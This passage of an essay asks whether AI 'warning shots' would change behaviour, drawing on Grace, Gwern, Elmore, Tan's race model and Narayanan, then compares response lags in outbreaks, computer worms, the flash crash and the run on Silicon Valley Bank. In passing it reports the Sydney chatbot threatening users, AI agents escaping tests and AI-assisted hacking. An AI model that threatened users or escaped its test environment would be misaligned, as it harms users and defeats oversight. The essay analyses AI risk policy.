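Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agrees with about half of this but thinks fire alarms are the wrong thing to look for, because people often ignore real ones. She mentions a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though she isn't sure how well this explains the deaths. If alarms don't reliably create common knowledge, they must help in a more modest way, perhaps by giving a cautious person something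 to point to besides his own judgement if others laugh at him. A published test result or a survey of AI researchers could do the same, without having to convince everyone at once.

Grace argues that embarrassment slows concern but doesn't stop it. As evidence accumulates, a few people speak up early despite ridicule, which makes it easier for others to follow. She says the world came to worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment when worrying became acceptable. A commenter on her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, at the discussion site LessWrong replied that there is little evidence of people coordinating well before a risk materialises, and gave COVID-19 as a counterexample.

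Yudkowsky expected opinion to stay about as murky as it was in 2017 until very near the end, while Grace expected concern to ratchet up. Some long-standing campaigners say that concern has risen very fast since the start of 2026, which supports Grace's prediction. The statements by Amodei and Hassabis are weaker support than they seem. Both men took AI risk seriously years earlier, so their views are little evidence of what sceptics now think. Grace herself doubts that the gradual process is fast enough.

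### One event, several readings

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected to the term "warning shot" in response to the 2023 Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. He argues that people infer a warning shot rather than observe one, because by definition nothing terrible has happened yet. One person can say that it was close and another that the danger was exaggerated. A threat from a system too weak to carry it out may even look funny. The developer patches the behaviour, users get used to it, and the next case isn't news. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance, and it is why investigators of major accidents so often find many earlier signs that were ignored.

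If Gwern is right, "I will worry when there is a warning shot" is circular, because it only means that the speaker will be convinced by whatever convinces him. He could avoid this by naming the event in advance. A company that writes down which incident would make it stop training can still reinterpret that incident later, but outsiders will be able to see this.

Even if an AI incident persuaded no one, it could still give engineers a real failure to study. Aviation became safe largely because investigators reconstruct each crash in detail and engineers correct what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, reject the comparison. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace a model's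 behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This objection is fair for causes inside the model. But when an AI agent escapes from a test, part of the cause may be an open network connection or a password left in a file, and an investigator can find and fix those without understanding the model.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that a disaster teaches only people who already have a model of the risk. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients by different means in different hospitals. The first reports blame a power cut in one place and a bad software update in another. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has settled on an explanation or lost interest, and others disagree about what the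 true story implies.

Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had spent years working out what various AI capabilities would mean for civilisation, so a computer that could hold a conversation immediately changed her sense of how much time was left. She attributes her reaction mostly to that earlier thinking. Some of her readers answered that public attention comes in bursts and that campaigners should prepare for those "windows of opportunity". This is compatible with her view, since people who have prepared for an opportunity can make better use of it.

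Preparation can also backfire, because an event has to be somewhat surprising to change anyone's mind. A person who fully expects AI-assisted cyberattacks learns little from the next one. Elmore avoided this problem with ChatGPT because she knew what such a system would mean but hadn't expected to see one so soon.

### A checklist applied to a cyberattack

Some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development have turned these worries into a list of conditions that a successful warning shot must meet. One case they consider is a cyberattack in which AI helps disable a service that society depends on. The table lists the conditions and how well such an attack would meet each one.

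| Condition | A cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Probably met. Attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, before capable AI agents existed, and hackers have since used AI agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies. |
| It comes early enough | Plausible, because today's AI systems can already help attackers. |
| People feel it | Met if daily life stops. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States led to fuel shortages and panic buying. The Ukrainian power cut lasted only hours and made little impression outside the security field. |
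| It is sudden | Doubtful. Attacks could become more frequent and severe by small steps. |
| It is unexpected | Doubtful. Such attacks are familiar from the news and from films, so the damage or the AI's skill would have to be exceptional. |
| People attribute it to AI | Often feasible. In the Mexican case, the speed of the code changes pointed to AI. |
| It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful. The likeliest reaction is to buy more AI for defence, and during a conflict the anger would go to the enemy state. |
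| A workable response is ready | Depends on earlier preparation more than on the attack. |

Other events fail to meet different conditions. People would certainly notice a pandemic that somebody created with AI's help, but they might never attribute it to AI. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza, and a virus may carry no trace of the software used to design it.

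The list is stricter than necessary because each event is judged alone, although several incidents together might meet conditions that none of them meets individually. A response also counts as successful only if people restrain AI development. Someone who thinks cyberattacks are the main danger would be satisfied if an attack led to faster patching and better backups. That response is a failure only to those who think the attack was evidence of a larger danger that patching won't address.

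### Too little, or the wrong thing

Soares used COVID-19 as a test of how governments respond to warnings. In early 2021 he advised fellow campaigners to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI policy. He reasoned that if governments wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or virulent in the laboratory, after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, they would hardly restrain AI, which has far more money behind it. The argument doesn't require that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, since even a small chance that it did should have been enough to justify a ban. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he reports that the campaigners had achieved almost nothing.

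One reader replied with cases in which governments took strong action, sometimes before any disaster. They included preparing for the Y2K computer bug, tracking asteroids and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Another reader had watched pandemic policy in Britain and concluded that governments were easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that all of those problems were easier than AI, so a government would have to do better than any has before to handle AI successfully.

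Another reply was that campaigners in other fields expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so two years of failure prove little. If so, governments may still be willing to act on a warning, but slowly. By August 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, the United States seemed inclined to stop public funding of gain-of-function research, though there was hardly any international coordination, according to a note on the If Anyone Builds It website.

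A government can also respond energetically to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. They imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have detected the terrorist's deception. Either conclusion would speed up the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, which is the danger they fear most. They consider such confusion likely because they think a superintelligence would not fail in a clumsy, survivable way. Any disaster that people survive would probably involve a weaker system, so its lessons would seem to be about weaker systems.

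Rules written in a panic might also fall mainly on the most careful developers, if they work where regulation is strictest. But the Iraq war supports a second lesson, which Yudkowsky and Soares draw themselves. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the September 11 attacks gave them the opportunity. People who have a bill drafted before an AI disaster could similarly shape the response, for better or worse.

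### Why a larger danger need not slow a race

Even people who understand a warning perfectly may carry on if they are in a race. David Tan, a finance scholar, models this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals can each deploy AGI. A working AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It turns out safe with probability π, and if it doesn't, each rival suffers damage D. The rival who comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

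leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The follower saves the cost of deployment but suffers the catastrophe just the same. Each rival prefers to lead if the first line is larger than the second. Since the damage term is identical in both, it cancels, which leaves

(1 − 2S) × π × V > I.

D cancels out, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. In an invented example, V is 40, I is 10, π is 80%, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. The leader can expect 32 − 20 − 10 = 2 and the follower −20, so leading is better by 22. If a warning shot then convinces both rivals that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, D rises to 200, and the leader can expect −18 and the follower −40. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but leading is still better than following by 22.

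A rival in this situation deploys at an expected loss because coming second would be worse. Tan calls this the "suicide region". In the example, the region covers prizes worth 12.5 to 37.5 before the warning and 12.5 to 62.5 after it.

The result is worse if each rival believes its own AGI would be safer than the other's. If each puts the chance of a safe outcome at 80% with its own system and 70% with the rival's, the advantage of leading rises from 32 before the warning to 42 after it, so a warning shot would speed up the race.

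All of this assumes that if one rival waits, the other deploys. If both wait, each gets zero, and D affects the choice again. Against a rival that waits, deploying is worth 2 before the warning and −18 after it, so the warning removes the incentive to break a truce. A RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) has the same structure, and in it mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals who have not started racing, whereas his are already racing. In either model, a warning is much more useful if each side can verify that the other has stopped. Tan proposes independent audits and monitoring of computing hardware, but adds that monitoring could set off a final sprint if it showed that one side was about to finish.

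Tan also treats a warning shot only as information about D. Developers could instead learn from an incident that they control their systems less well than they thought. That would lower π, which doesn't cancel out of the formula. If both rivals cut their estimate of π from 80% to 40%, the advantage of leading in the original example shrinks from 22 to 6, and for prizes worth less than 25 it disappears. Under the model's formula, then, evidence that the systems are unreliable restrains a race more than evidence that a failure would be terrible.

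The cancellation happens at any value of S, not only when the winner takes all (S close to zero). S determines how strong the pressure to lead is. If the follower keeps a quarter of the value, the advantage of leading in the example drops from 22 to 6, and at 40% it is gone.

The assumption looks wrong for the AI products on sale now, because several companies sell comparable models and coming second with a new one doesn't put a company out of business. Tan, however, has in mind a future AGI that gives its owner dominance over every rival. The research speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe could turn a small lead into a large one, although rivals might also catch up by copying. A catastrophe that harms all the companies is also a special case. When a company's agent breaks into someone else's computers, that company alone faces the lawsuits and lost customers. Such private losses don't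 cancel out, so companies have more reason to heed warnings about ordinary releases than about the final step to AGI.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In one, a developer deposits money before deploying AGI and loses it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan's formula puts the necessary deposit at twice D, or 200 in the example, and he concedes that nobody could pay it if D stands for global ruin. But the formula assumes the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI fails, whereas the scheme he describes takes the money for any uncertified deployment. If the developer is certain to lose the deposit by deploying uncertified, 40 would be enough.

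The other remedy is a treaty that guarantees the runner-up part of the gains. In the example, a 40% share would make both rivals wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. A warning shot could therefore slow the race if it led governments to adopt such measures.

### The case for learning from incidents

People have generally learned to live with new technologies by correcting what went wrong, and AI may spread slowly enough for them to do so again. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. A new capability changes little until companies have built products with it, reorganised their work and satisfied regulators. If harm also depends on these steps, its doubling time is long, and there is proportionally more time for every response. On catastrophic risks,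 Narayanan thinks "we have work to do but we're on track".

One can also calculate the value of waiting for evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, and that there is a 30% chance the danger is real. Adopting the rule now costs 10. A government that waits for an incident to show whether the danger is real will need the rule only 30% of the time, so it can expect to pay 3. Waiting therefore saves an expected 7, but it also adds an expected loss of 30 × p, where p is the chance that a real danger strikes before the rule takes effect. Waiting is the better choice if p is below about 23%. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, that limit falls to about 2.3%.

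The calculation is a good argument for patience about moderate harms that develop slowly. For very large harms, it holds only if the response is almost certain to come in time. It also assumes that the incident settles the question, which Gwern and Yudkowsky deny. The same logic applies to developers, who could wait for better evidence before an irreversible deployment. Tan cites earlier research on patent races in which enough uncertainty leads both rivals to hold back.

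Slow diffusion is a weaker defence against misuse than against economic disruption, because a criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor, prominent defenders of the gradual view, explain that their argument about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society. They want policymakers to invest heavily in these defences rather than wait for a disaster, and warn that policymakers will otherwise be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures.

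*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two researchers, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but only "at first". If so, a few years of mild incidents would give people practice at responding, but would also lead them to overestimate how much time they will have to respond to the next one.

Some campaigners made a different optimistic argument in 2026, that concern can grow without any catastrophe. They said most people are inattentive or misinformed rather than indifferent, and that job losses or less harmful incidents such as the Hugging Face breach can draw their attention. Politicians also have a personal stake that they lack in most policy questions, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments also grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

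The nuclear comparison shows that abstract reasoning can move governments, but in that case it led them to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on the details. Tan's model would predict something similar for AI, in which leaders take the danger seriously but race anyway. Critics of the campaigners' argument add that most people form beliefs about such matters emotionally. One suggests vivid fictional scenarios as a substitute for a real disaster.

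### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1900 could have designed streets around something other than the car, but they had not seen the traffic jams and smog that cars would cause. By the time those problems appeared, suburbs had been built that people could reach only by driving. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For AI, that would favour releasing a model in stages through the developer's own servers over publishing its weights.

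The International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" specific to fast-moving AI. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may impose unnecessary or ineffective measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprotected, because AI capabilities can improve in sudden leaps.

Collingridge was concerned with society's dependence on a technology, and his dilemma could take decades to develop. The evidence dilemma can arise within months, even for a system that hardly anyone uses yet. The two dilemmas call for somewhat different warnings. An incident helps with Collingridge's dilemma if it comes before society depends on AI, even when the response takes years. To help with the evidence dilemma, an incident has to come early enough for a measure to take effect before the next leap in capability.

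### Which premises are empirical

Much of the disagreement concerns facts that somebody could check, at least in part.

| Disputed premise | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Fear of looking foolish keeps people from acting on signs of danger. | Whether people react differently alone and in company, and whether one person speaking up changes what the others do |
| Concern grows gradually without a single alarm. | Surveys that repeat the same questions over several years |
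| Only people with a prior model of the risk learn from an incident. | How informed and uninformed people interpret the same event |
| Institutions that ignored one danger sign will mishandle the next. | What companies and governments changed after earlier failures |
| Responses to disasters often miss the cause. | Whether the rules adopted after past disasters addressed what investigators found |
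| Coming second in AI is worth almost nothing. | The revenue and survival of companies that were late with a capability |
| AI harms spread slowly enough to correct. | The time from a new capability to its first criminal use, compared with the time defenders need |

Nobody can yet observe whether a survivable incident will precede a catastrophe, or whether a superintelligence would make clumsy mistakes on the way. Weaker systems provide only indirect evidence on both questions. Other parts of the dispute are about values. Data can show how often a sensitive system gives false alarms, but people still have to decide how many they will accept to avoid one disaster. They also have to decide whether improving defences without restraining AI development at all would count as heeding the warning.

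## How fast outbreaks, worms and market crashes were caught

Past hazards make it easier to judge whether institutions respond in time. Seven well-documented cases, from the SARS epidemic of 2003 to the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, show how long each step took. In most of them, someone knew of the danger well before it became urgent.

### SARS and COVID-19

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in the Chinese province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. In late January, provincial experts described the new pneumonia in a report, which the authorities kept secret. The World Health Organization (WHO) received official figures on 11 February 2003, when Guangdong had counted 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later, an infected doctor from the province spent a night in a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO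 issued a global alert on 12 March, 116 days after the first patient fell ill. Hospitals isolated patients, health workers traced their contacts, and on 5 July WHO declared the outbreak contained. WHO counted 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019. A hospital doctor reported a cluster of unusual pneumonias on 27 December, and the city announced 27 cases four days later. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome within two weeks of that announcement, whereas laboratories had not identified the SARS virus until four months after its first case. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. A week later WHO declared an international emergency, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China.

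Health authorities recognised COVID-19 much sooner than SARS but still failed to contain it, probably mainly because of the silent transmission that Thompson and colleagues point to. Isolation still worked against SARS after thousands of people had fallen ill, but for isolation alone to contain COVID-19, it had to start far sooner, and a month was already too long to wait.

Stronger measures kept containment possible for longer in some places. New Zealand closed its border and went into lockdown in late March 2020 with about 200 known cases, and by 8 June it had no active ones. But New Zealand is an island state that acted after watching other countries fail, so its success doesn't prove that the whole world could have done the same. Comparing SARS with COVID-19 also can't isolate the effect of silent transmission, because COVID-19 caused many more unrecorded mild cases, and far more people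 were travelling from China in 2020 than in 2003.

### What a week was worth

The United States had more warning than Wuhan. It recorded its first imported case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, but states and cities began to restrict contact only in mid-March, eight weeks later.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated the harm caused by one or two of those weeks of delay. They modelled 3,142 counties linked by commuting and other travel, and fitted the model to daily cases and deaths from 21 February to 3 May to estimate how fast the virus was spreading each day. They then shifted the estimates from 15 March onwards one or two weeks earlier and reran the model.

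In the study's preprint, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 (95% range 28,000 to 42,000) of the deaths reported by 3 May, or 54%. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 58,000, or 89%. In the New York metropolitan area, acting one week earlier would have prevented 86% of deaths. That would leave about a seventh of the deaths, as expected if the epidemic there was doubling every two and a half days.

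The calculation assumes that people would have reduced their contacts just as much a week earlier, when far fewer of them had seen anyone fall ill. Pei and his co-authors acknowledge that uncertainty, economic worries and low awareness of the risk would have made this difficult. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins object that the model lumps all control measures together, so officials can't use its results to decide which measure to bring forward. The estimate is best read as the harm done by the delay, not as evidence that a government could easily have avoided it.

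Models of other countries produced similar results. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such work, one model put the total by the end of April at 40,991 cases if measures had started five days earlier, and at 351,874 if they had started five days later. In a model of Germany, shifting the start by five days changed the number of cases at least threefold. These models all assume near-exponential growth until the measures begin, so a few days' difference was bound to have a large effect on the results.

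*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* looked at when daily cases and deaths peaked and found a much weaker effect. When the study treated the timing of orders as a continuous variable, timing changed the date of the peak by only about a day, though regions that acted late peaked noticeably later than the rest. But the date of the peak is a poor measure of success, because an order can save many lives by lowering the peak without moving it.

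Pei and colleagues also simulated what would happen if every county relaxed its restrictions on 4 May and each infected person then passed the virus to 1.5 others. Confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks, because the earlier restrictions had reduced infections and cases are confirmed days after infection. An official watching the daily count would have thought relaxing was safe while infections were already rising. In the simulation, waiting three weeks instead of two to restore the restrictions led to about 32,000 more deaths by 1 July.

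### Seven days, one day, seven days

Since 2021, public health specialists have promoted the 7-1-7 target, under which health workers have seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day from detection to notify the responsible authority, and the next seven days to complete seven early response actions. These actions are to start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, treat patients and control infection in health facilities, begin protective measures in the community, inform the public, and set up coordination. WHO included the target in its programme of work published in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand.

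For *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (2023), Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to establish the date of each step in 41 public health events between 2018 and 2022.

| Step | Target | Median | Events that met the target | Commonest bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 22 of 41 (54%) | Health workers were unaware of the disease or didn't suspect it |
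| Notification | 1 day | Same day | 29 of 41 (71%) | Whoever detected the event didn't tell the authority |
| All early response actions | 7 days | 8 days | 20 of 41 (49%) | Money and other resources weren't ready |

Only 11 events (27%) met all three targets. If the steps had been independent, about 19% would have, so places that did well at one step tended to do well at the others. The medians also don't show how slow the worst cases were. The slowest detection took 157 days and the slowest response took 72.

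Officials took at least one response action within a day of notification in 80% of the events, but completed all the response actions within a week in fewer than half. Common problems were delays in laboratory confirmation, a lack of funds, and shortages of vaccines, medicines and protective equipment. Some of these problems are cheap to fix. Nigeria set up a fund that could pay for an outbreak investigation immediately, and the median time to respond there fell from six days to two.

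Performance varied widely by disease. Six of the eleven outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met the full target, but none of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio or yellow fever did. To explain the difference, Bochner and colleagues point to coordination, since a measles outbreak often involves several units within a health ministry.

These figures describe only the events studied and are not estimates for the five countries or the world. Officials selected events that had usable records and graded their own performance, and the sample could not include outbreaks that nobody detected. The study also does not test whether meeting the target saves lives, leaving that question for later work. SARS was contained even though it would have missed the detection target by months.

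Ebola allows a better comparison because the virus was the same in Guinea and Nigeria. Health workers in Guinea misdiagnosed it for months after an outbreak began in late 2013, and more than 11,000 people died across West Africa. In July 2014 an infected traveller from Liberia collapsed at Lagos airport. Doctors suspected Ebola and had it confirmed within three days, and Nigeria modelled its response on an emergency centre it had already built to fight polio. Twenty people fell ill and eight died. Doctors in Lagos also had the advantage of knowing that Ebola was in the region, which their colleagues in Guinea had not known the previous winter.

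The three limits add up to fifteen days. At New York's pace in March 2020, cases would double six times in that period, turning one case into 64. Contact tracers can cope with 64 cases, so the target makes sense for an outbreak that starts from a single patient. Meeting it would not have been enough for the United States in mid-March, which already had thousands of known cases.

### Code Red and Slammer

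Computer worms show unusually clearly the difference between knowing about a danger and removing it, because investigators can date the patch. On 18 June 2001, the security firm eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm that exploited the flaw appeared on 12 July. Every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so the worm spread slowly and did little harm. Moore, Shannon and claffy's *Code-Red* found that on 19 July a version that chose addresses properly at random infected more than 359,000 machines in less than fourteen hours. At its peak, it infected over 2,000 a minute.

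Some people used the week's notice that the slow version had provided. Two eEye engineers received logs of the attacks on 13 July and worked through the night to analyze the worm. They found that infected machines would stop spreading it on the 20th and start flooding the White House website with traffic. The site's administrators moved it to a different numerical address, so the traffic didn't reach it.

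The owners of vulnerable machines did much less with the same information. The worm's code also showed that it would start spreading again on 1 August, and the news media covered this widely. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected addresses each day to see whether they had been patched. In the last week of July the patched share grew by an average of only 1.5% a day. It was 32% when the worm returned, and then rose to 64%. The second outbreak reached about 275,000 machines on its first day, roughly a quarter fewer than in July, and the researchers attribute the drop to patching. They comment that people seem to need a "global, catastrophic incident" before they respond to a known threat.

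This may be too harsh on the owners, because many may not have realised that the news about Code Red concerned them. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, although companies leave web servers on overnight. The researchers suspect that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Language also seems to have mattered. By mid-August owners had patched about 66% of the surveyed machines in Britain and 13% of those in China. On 19 July the worm also infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch, according to CAIDA, the internet research centre that monitored the outbreak.

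The Slammer worm struck just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, six months after a patch became available for the flaw it exploited in Microsoft's database software. It fit into a single packet of data and didn't need to wait for a reply from its target, so each infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. At Slammer's rate, one infection becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes only because the worm was clogging the networks it travelled through, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines.

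Network operators reacted quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many were blocking the port, or numbered channel, that Slammer used. Conditions for blocking it were ideal, because the worm was easy to recognise and the port carried little other important traffic. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The worm disrupted airline flights and cash machines. It carried no code to destroy data, but if it had, the filters would have come far too late to prevent the damage.

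Defenders had six months to install the patch that stopped the Slammer worm, but only a few minutes to block it with a filter once it began spreading. Most of the wasted time passed before the worm existed, when the danger was publicly known but nobody was under attack. In autumn 2026, security professionals complained that AI finds flaws faster than they can patch them. Their complaint concerns this same period, which becomes dangerous sooner if attackers can also turn a published flaw into a working attack more quickly.

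### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Filters against Slammer failed because operators had to notice the worm and decide what to do. On 6 May 2010 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had an automatic rule that didn't depend on people for either step. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, an investment firm started a program to sell about $4 billion of E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program sold about 35,000 contracts over the next thirteen minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net 80,000 in all, while those who wanted to increase them bought only 50,000. Prices fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes.

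At 2:45:28 an automatic rule called Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading on the exchange for five seconds. The rule applies when pending orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range in one cascade. According to the regulators' report, quoted by Drum (2010), some of the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared when trading resumed, and prices stabilised. The original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose. Slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, also show the rebound starting at the pause.

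The sequence strongly suggests that the pause helped, although a single event can't prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling. No official could have arranged the pause in time. Someone who noticed the final plunge as it began would have had a few minutes to work out whether it reflected real news, get permission to close one of the world's largest markets, and close it. The exchange had decided in advance when trading would pause, so nobody had to take these steps during the plunge.

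Rules set in advance contain only the harm they were designed for. The pause, for example, covered only E-Minis. In individual shares, buyers withdrew as the futures market was recovering, and investors traded some shares at a penny and others at $100,000 before prices returned to normal at about 3:00 p.m. Exchanges also had a rule for halting the whole stock market, adopted after the 1987 crash, but it required a fall of at least 10%, and the market's largest fall that day was about 9%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have triggered the halt.

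Regulators closed part of this gap within weeks. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for any covered share whose price moved 10% in five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An advisory committee later said that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if traders had important news to absorb, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports. On 6 May, buyers only needed time to return. If real bad news had caused the fall, a pause could have made it more orderly, but there would have been no reason to expect a reversal.

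### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Rates rose sharply in 2022, and the bonds lost value. The bank's published accounts showed that by the end of the year it had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Because it planned to hold them, it didn't have to deduct these losses from its capital, which was about $16 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so most customers stood to lose money if they didn't withdraw it before the bank failed.

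The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, had seen much of this. According to its April 2023 review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had criticised how it handled interest-rate risk and planned to downgrade its rating, but the bank failed before they did. Their work took months, which had been adequate as long as depositors stayed calm.

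On the evening of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Many of its customers were technology companies that shared investors and constantly exchanged information, and they could move their money online. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion were waiting the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. The withdrawals were about 25 times as fast as those at Washington Mutual, where customers took out $16.7 billion in the ten days before it failed in 2008.

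The announcement was part of an attempt to repair the bank. Telling people about a bank's weakness can set off a run, a problem that epidemics and worms share to a lesser degree. Supervisors therefore have a reason to be discreet, and a fix should be almost complete before anyone hears about it. Emergency measures that exist only on paper also take a long time to use. The bank could have borrowed against its bonds from the Federal Reserve, but it had not tested the arrangement in 2022 and couldn't move enough collateral in time.

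Officials did better at keeping the panic from spreading to other banks. They closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all the bank's deposits and the Federal Reserve had announced a new lending programme for other banks. The weekend worked like a long trading pause, because most customers could do little until Monday. Regulators still closed Signature Bank that Sunday, and First Republic failed seven weeks later, but no general run on American banks followed.

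### Why some responses came in time

| Case | Recognition | Response | Size of the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | WHO's global alert came 116 days after the first known illness | Isolation and contact tracing over the next four months | 8,096 cases in all | Contained |
| Ebola in Nigeria, 2014 | Three days after the traveller arrived | Contact tracing began within days | 20 cases in all | Contained |
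| COVID-19 in the United States, 2020 | First imported case recorded on 20 January | Restrictions from mid-March | Thousands of known cases by then, and many unknown | Not contained |
| Code Red, 2001 | Flaw public 31 days before the fast version | Patch out for 23 days, but many owners hadn't installed it | 359,000 machines | Not contained |
| Slammer, 2003 | Flaw public for six months | Filters within an hour | At least 75,000 machines | Not contained |
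| Flash crash, 2010 | Automatic | Automatic five-second pause | Price down more than 5% in under five minutes | E-Mini recovered, but disorder continued in individual shares |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Supervisors knew of weaknesses well before the run | Closure less than two days after the announcement | $42 billion withdrawn | Bank failed, wider panic mostly contained |

In each success, the measure used still worked at the scale the harm had reached. Isolation could still stop SARS after thousands of cases, and a trading pause could still steady the E-Mini after a fall of 5%. Early recognition does not distinguish the successes from the failures. SARS had one of the slowest starts in the table and was still contained, while the flaws that let Code Red and Slammer spread were public before either worm existed.

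The number of people who had to act also mattered. One exchange could stop all trading in the E-Mini, and one government could guarantee a bank's deposits. To stop Code Red, hundreds of thousands of computer owners each had to install a patch from Microsoft, and many didn't know they needed it. An AI company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, much as the exchange could stop trading. Once it has published a model's weights, it depends on everyone who has a copy to act, as Microsoft depended on computer owners.

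A third difference is how much harm a false alarm does. If Stop Logic halts a healthy market, traders lose five seconds, so the exchange can let a computer decide on weak evidence. Closing a city's schools and businesses for an outbreak that would have died out anyway is extremely expensive, so officials wait for better evidence. In the COVID-19 models, that wait causes most of the damage. An organisation that wants to act early against a fast hazard therefore needs at least one measure that does little harm when used by mistake. Suspending an AI agent's internet access for an hour might qualify, but withdrawing a model that millions of businesses depend on would not.

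### How far seven cases can be trusted

We can't use these seven cases to estimate how often early warning succeeds. They are well recorded because they became famous, and the list omits worms that died out after infecting a few machines and outbreaks that were stopped locally and never reported. The cases also differ in many ways at once, and with so few of them, almost any plausible explanation will fit.

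A different choice of cases would weaken the argument for automatic rules in particular. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for fifteen minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The rule closed the markets early that day and again on 7 January, when investors could trade for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended it that evening. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell as the index approached the threshold, for fear of being unable to sell later, and so had helped push the index past it.

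## How long disasters and slow hazards took to change the rules

After an outbreak or a worm is contained, preventing the next emergency usually takes new rules, which have their own reaction lag. Somebody has to accept that the danger is real, draft a remedy, overcome opposition from the people who would pay for it, and enforce it. Depending on the hazard, this has taken from a few months to a century.

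### Asbestos and the ozone layer

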